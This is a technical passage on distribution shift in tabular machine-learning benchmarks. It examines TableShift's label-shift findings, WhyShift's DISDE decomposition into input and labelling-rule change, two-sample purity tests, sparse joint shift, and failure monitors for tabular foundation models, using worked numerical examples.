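On some tasks, the change in class mix explains the whole accuracy gap. All 12 models that Gardner and colleagues tested on childhood lead scored about 97.1% on the ID test and 92.0% on the OOD test, which is what a model would score by answering "no" for every child. Such a model gets every "no" case right and every "yes" case wrong in both test sets, so the formula assigns all 5.1 points to the class mix and none to changes within classes. The same is true of nearly every model on the sepsis task. These gaps can't be used to judge whether the models cope with unfamiliar patients, because the models had learned almost nothing about whom to flag.

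The opposite is true of ASSISTments, where the tuned model's accuracy fell 34.5 points, from 93.6% to 59.1%. At 93.6% ID accuracy, the model's accuracy on the two classes can differ by at most 21 points (100% on "correct" and 79% on "incorrect"). The class mix can then explain at most 0.258 × 0.21, or 5.4 points, of the drop. With the terms in the other order, the limit is 18.7 points. Changes within classes must therefore account for at least 15 points, even though this is one of the tasks with the most label change.

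A correlation across tasks thus doesn't show that label change caused the loss of accuracy on any one task. The choice of splits may also have strengthened the correlation. Where several held-out groups seemed equally reasonable, Gardner and colleagues chose the one with the largest loss of accuracy. They also rejected a split of the sepsis data by hospital because it produced no loss. Selecting for large losses can favour groups with unusual class frequencies.

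TableShift tested two methods designed to withstand label shift, and neither removed the gaps. On public insurance, one of them scored 77.6% on the ID test and 36.4% on the OOD test. These are again the scores of a model that always answers "no".

Their measures of the other two shifts had no clear relation to the loss of accuracy, but this is weak evidence that those shifts don't matter. The measure for concept shift compares a network's internal features on the two sets of inputs and doesn't use the labels, so it can't detect a change in p(y|x). Its correlation with the measure for covariate shift was 0.99, but two intensive-care tasks had values in the tens of billions on both measures, and those two tasks alone could produce that correlation.

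### WhyShift: did the inputs or the labelling rule change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, instead examined what made up the loss in performance. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, moving home and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The researchers ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly training on one state or city and testing on another.

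To attribute a loss to inputs or to the labelling rule, they used an existing method called DISDE. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x under the training domain's labelling rule, and R_Q(x) its error rate under the test domain's. DISDE introduces a third distribution of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

It then goes from the training domain to the test domain in three steps, where E means an average over the named distribution:

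1. **Change the inputs from P to S:** E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
2. **Change the labelling rule:** E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
3. **Change the inputs from S to Q:** E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

The three differences add up to the total increase in error. Steps 1 and 3 count as input shift, and step 2 counts as a change in p(y|x).

Suppose 80% of people in the training domain work in offices and 20% on farms, and the test domain has the reverse. S has equal shares of each. The model's error rate is 10% on office workers and 20% on farm workers under the training domain's labelling rule, and 25% and 30% under the test domain's. The average error is 12% on the training domain and rises to 15% on S with the training rule, 27.5% on S with the test rule, and 29% on the test domain. The change in inputs accounts for 4.5 points of the 17-point increase, and the change in labelling rule accounts for 12.5, or 74%.

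#### Why the domains must overlap

Step 2 compares two labelling rules on the same inputs, so it needs inputs that occur in both domains. If the test domain includes miners and the training domain has none, the data can't show how the training domain's rule would have labelled them. S gives miners zero weight, so step 3 counts any errors on them as input shift, even if the labelling rule for miners is unusual.

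In practice, p(x) and q(x) are unknown, so Liu and colleagues train a "domain classifier" to estimate the probability π(x) that an input came from the test domain. With equal numbers of examples from the two domains, each training example gets a weight proportional to π(x) and each test example a weight proportional to 1 − π(x). A Californian whose features could easily belong to a Puerto Rican therefore gets more weight than one whose features could not. If the domain classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, very few examples get more than a negligible weight, and the attribution means little.

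#### What the attributions showed

The table gives the loss for a tuned decision-tree model and the share of that loss that DISDE attributes to p(y|x). The last column shows how well a straight line predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy across all the models, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Training → test | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to p(y\|x) | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
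| Taxi rides | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

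The last row is a useful test of DISDE because Liu and colleagues deliberately created a covariate shift in it by changing the proportions of people under and over 25. DISDE correctly attributed none of the loss to the labelling rule.

Among all pairs with losses of more than 8 points, p(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss in 87% and over 60% of it in 70%. Elsewhere, the paper says 80% of such losses are mainly due to p(y|x), and it doesn't reconcile the figures. It also says there are 169 such pairs, but its appendix shows that this total includes pairs with smaller losses. Of the 169 pairs, 150 compare US states using census data, with only California, Mississippi and Nebraska as training states. The finding is therefore much better supported for census data than for tabular data in general.

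TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy, while the fits in the top five rows are weak. Gardner and colleagues pooled easy and hard tasks, which can produce a strong correlation even if, within any one task, models with higher ID accuracy do little better on the OOD test.

#### A label shift can look like a new labelling rule

DISDE has no separate term for label shift, which usually changes p(y|x) through Bayes' rule. In the two-class example from the beginning, the label shift left accuracy at 80%, but DISDE would attribute a loss of 6.9 points to p(y|x) and a gain of 6.9 points to the inputs.

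In Puerto Rico, 10.6% of people in the data earn at least $50,000, compared with 41.1% in California. TableShift would record this difference as a large label change, while WhyShift records it as a change in p(y|x), so the two benchmarks' main findings may partly describe the same thing. Neither shows concept shift, which would mean that annotators would label the same record differently.

The labelling rule can also appear to change because a column is missing. As with the coloured digits, whether the rule has changed depends on what counts as the input. When Liu and colleagues added each person's ability to speak English, the loss from California to Puerto Rico fell from about 10 points to about 2. The extra column made no significant difference for South Dakota, where they had attributed 65% of a 9.9-point loss to p(y|x) in an earlier version of their paper.

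Knowing where the rule differs can also help improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a small decision tree to find the people for whom models trained on the two domains disagreed most. These included college graduates in business and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican examples from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

### Testing whether the inputs changed within each class

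Label shift requires p(x|y) to stay fixed, and a classifier two-sample test can check this directly. It trains a new classifier to tell ID examples from OOD examples, much like the domain classifier in WhyShift, but works on one class at a time:

1. Take equal numbers of examples of one class from the two test sets.
2. Replace their labels with "ID" and "OOD".
3. Train a classifier on half of them and measure its AUROC on the other half.
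4. Shuffle the "ID" and "OOD" labels and repeat many times, to see how often chance alone gives as high a score.

Running the test on all classes together would not distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the two-class example, label shift alone reduces the share of examples with the feature from 50% to 26%, which is enough to separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.62. Within each class, the feature is as common as before, so the AUROC is 0.50.

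The expected result depends on what the designer says the split contains:

| Check | Pure label shift | Covariate shift with fixed class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | Differ | Match |
| AUROC within classes | About 0.5 in every class | Above 0.5 in at least some classes |
| Labels of matching inputs | May differ, through Bayes' rule | Match |

The two-sample test can't check the last row for a covariate-shift split. DISDE can if the domains overlap, and so can Oda's method, which checks whether the labels help tell the two sides of the split apart.

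The test can give misleading results for several reasons. With 20 classes and a 5% significance level, one class will fail on average even in a perfect split. A class with only 20 examples will usually pass even if its inputs have shifted. Examples from one domain often resemble each other, so any two groups of cameras or hospitals will look different. To account for this, the designer should keep each domain on one side when dividing the data in step 3, and shuffle whole domains in step 4. An AUROC near 0.5 may mean only that the new classifier was too weak to find the difference.

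### When labels and a few features change together

Some splits fail all these purity checks but still have a simple explanation. In a sparse joint shift, the labels and a few features change together, but the distribution of the remaining features given those labels and features stays the same. During an outbreak, patients might be older and more likely to have the disease, while scans of patients with the same age and disease status look the same as before.

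Suppose class 2 in the first example consists of sick patients and class 1 of healthy ones. The classifier's accuracy depends on age, and is the same in both test sets:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (class 1) | 100% | 85% |
| Sick (class 2) | 70% | 40% |

If two thirds of each class are younger in the ID test and one third in the OOD test, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on healthy patients and from 60% to 50% on sick ones. These accuracies match the first example, so the change in age explains all 7.5 points that the formula assigned to changes within classes.

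To check for this, a designer can replace the classes in the formula with combinations of class and age, and run the two-sample test within each combination. If the second part of the gap vanishes and the AUROC is about 0.5 in every combination, age and class are enough to explain the shift. OOD-Chameleon creates this kind of shift on purpose when it samples by cells.

As with OOD-Chameleon's cells, the approach works only for a few features. Trying many features until one explains the gap can also give a false answer, so the designer should confirm the result on examples not used in the search.

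### How tabular foundation models use such splits

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, train once on millions of artificial tables. They then take a labelled table as input and classify new rows without further training. In November 2026, *When to Trust a PFN* used 14 datasets to test whether monitors could warn that these models were about to fail. Seven were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or texts that other networks had converted into rows of numbers.

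The paper describes the splits as various forms of covariate shift and puts pure label shift and concept shift outside its scope. It then calls a split harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. Harm is separate from whether a split is pure covariate shift, and two-sample tests are bad at detecting it. A kernel test that compares inputs directly raised an alarm virtually every time on five of the seven harmless splits. The inputs had indeed changed, but accuracy depends only on how much of the data falls where the model is wrong, and inputs can change a great deal among examples that the model gets right. The paper's own monitor raised fewer alarms on the harmless splits, but still nearly always raised one on those for bank marketing and diabetes readmission.

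Class frequencies also appear to change in some of these splits. On Adult Income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points in the held-out data because, according to the paper, fewer women have high incomes, so answering "low income" is right more often. On Covertype, where the task is to identify forest type, accuracy fell by 83.5 points, and the held-out elevations contain mostly subalpine species.

Sorting splits by overall accuracy can therefore hide a drop in accuracy on one class. Suppose high earners make up 30% of the ID test, and a model is right about 95% of low earners and 60% of high earners. In the OOD test, high earners make up 10%, and the model is right about 45% of them and still 95% of low earners. Overall accuracy rises from 84.5% to 90%, so the split would count as harmless even though accuracy on high earners fell by 15 points.
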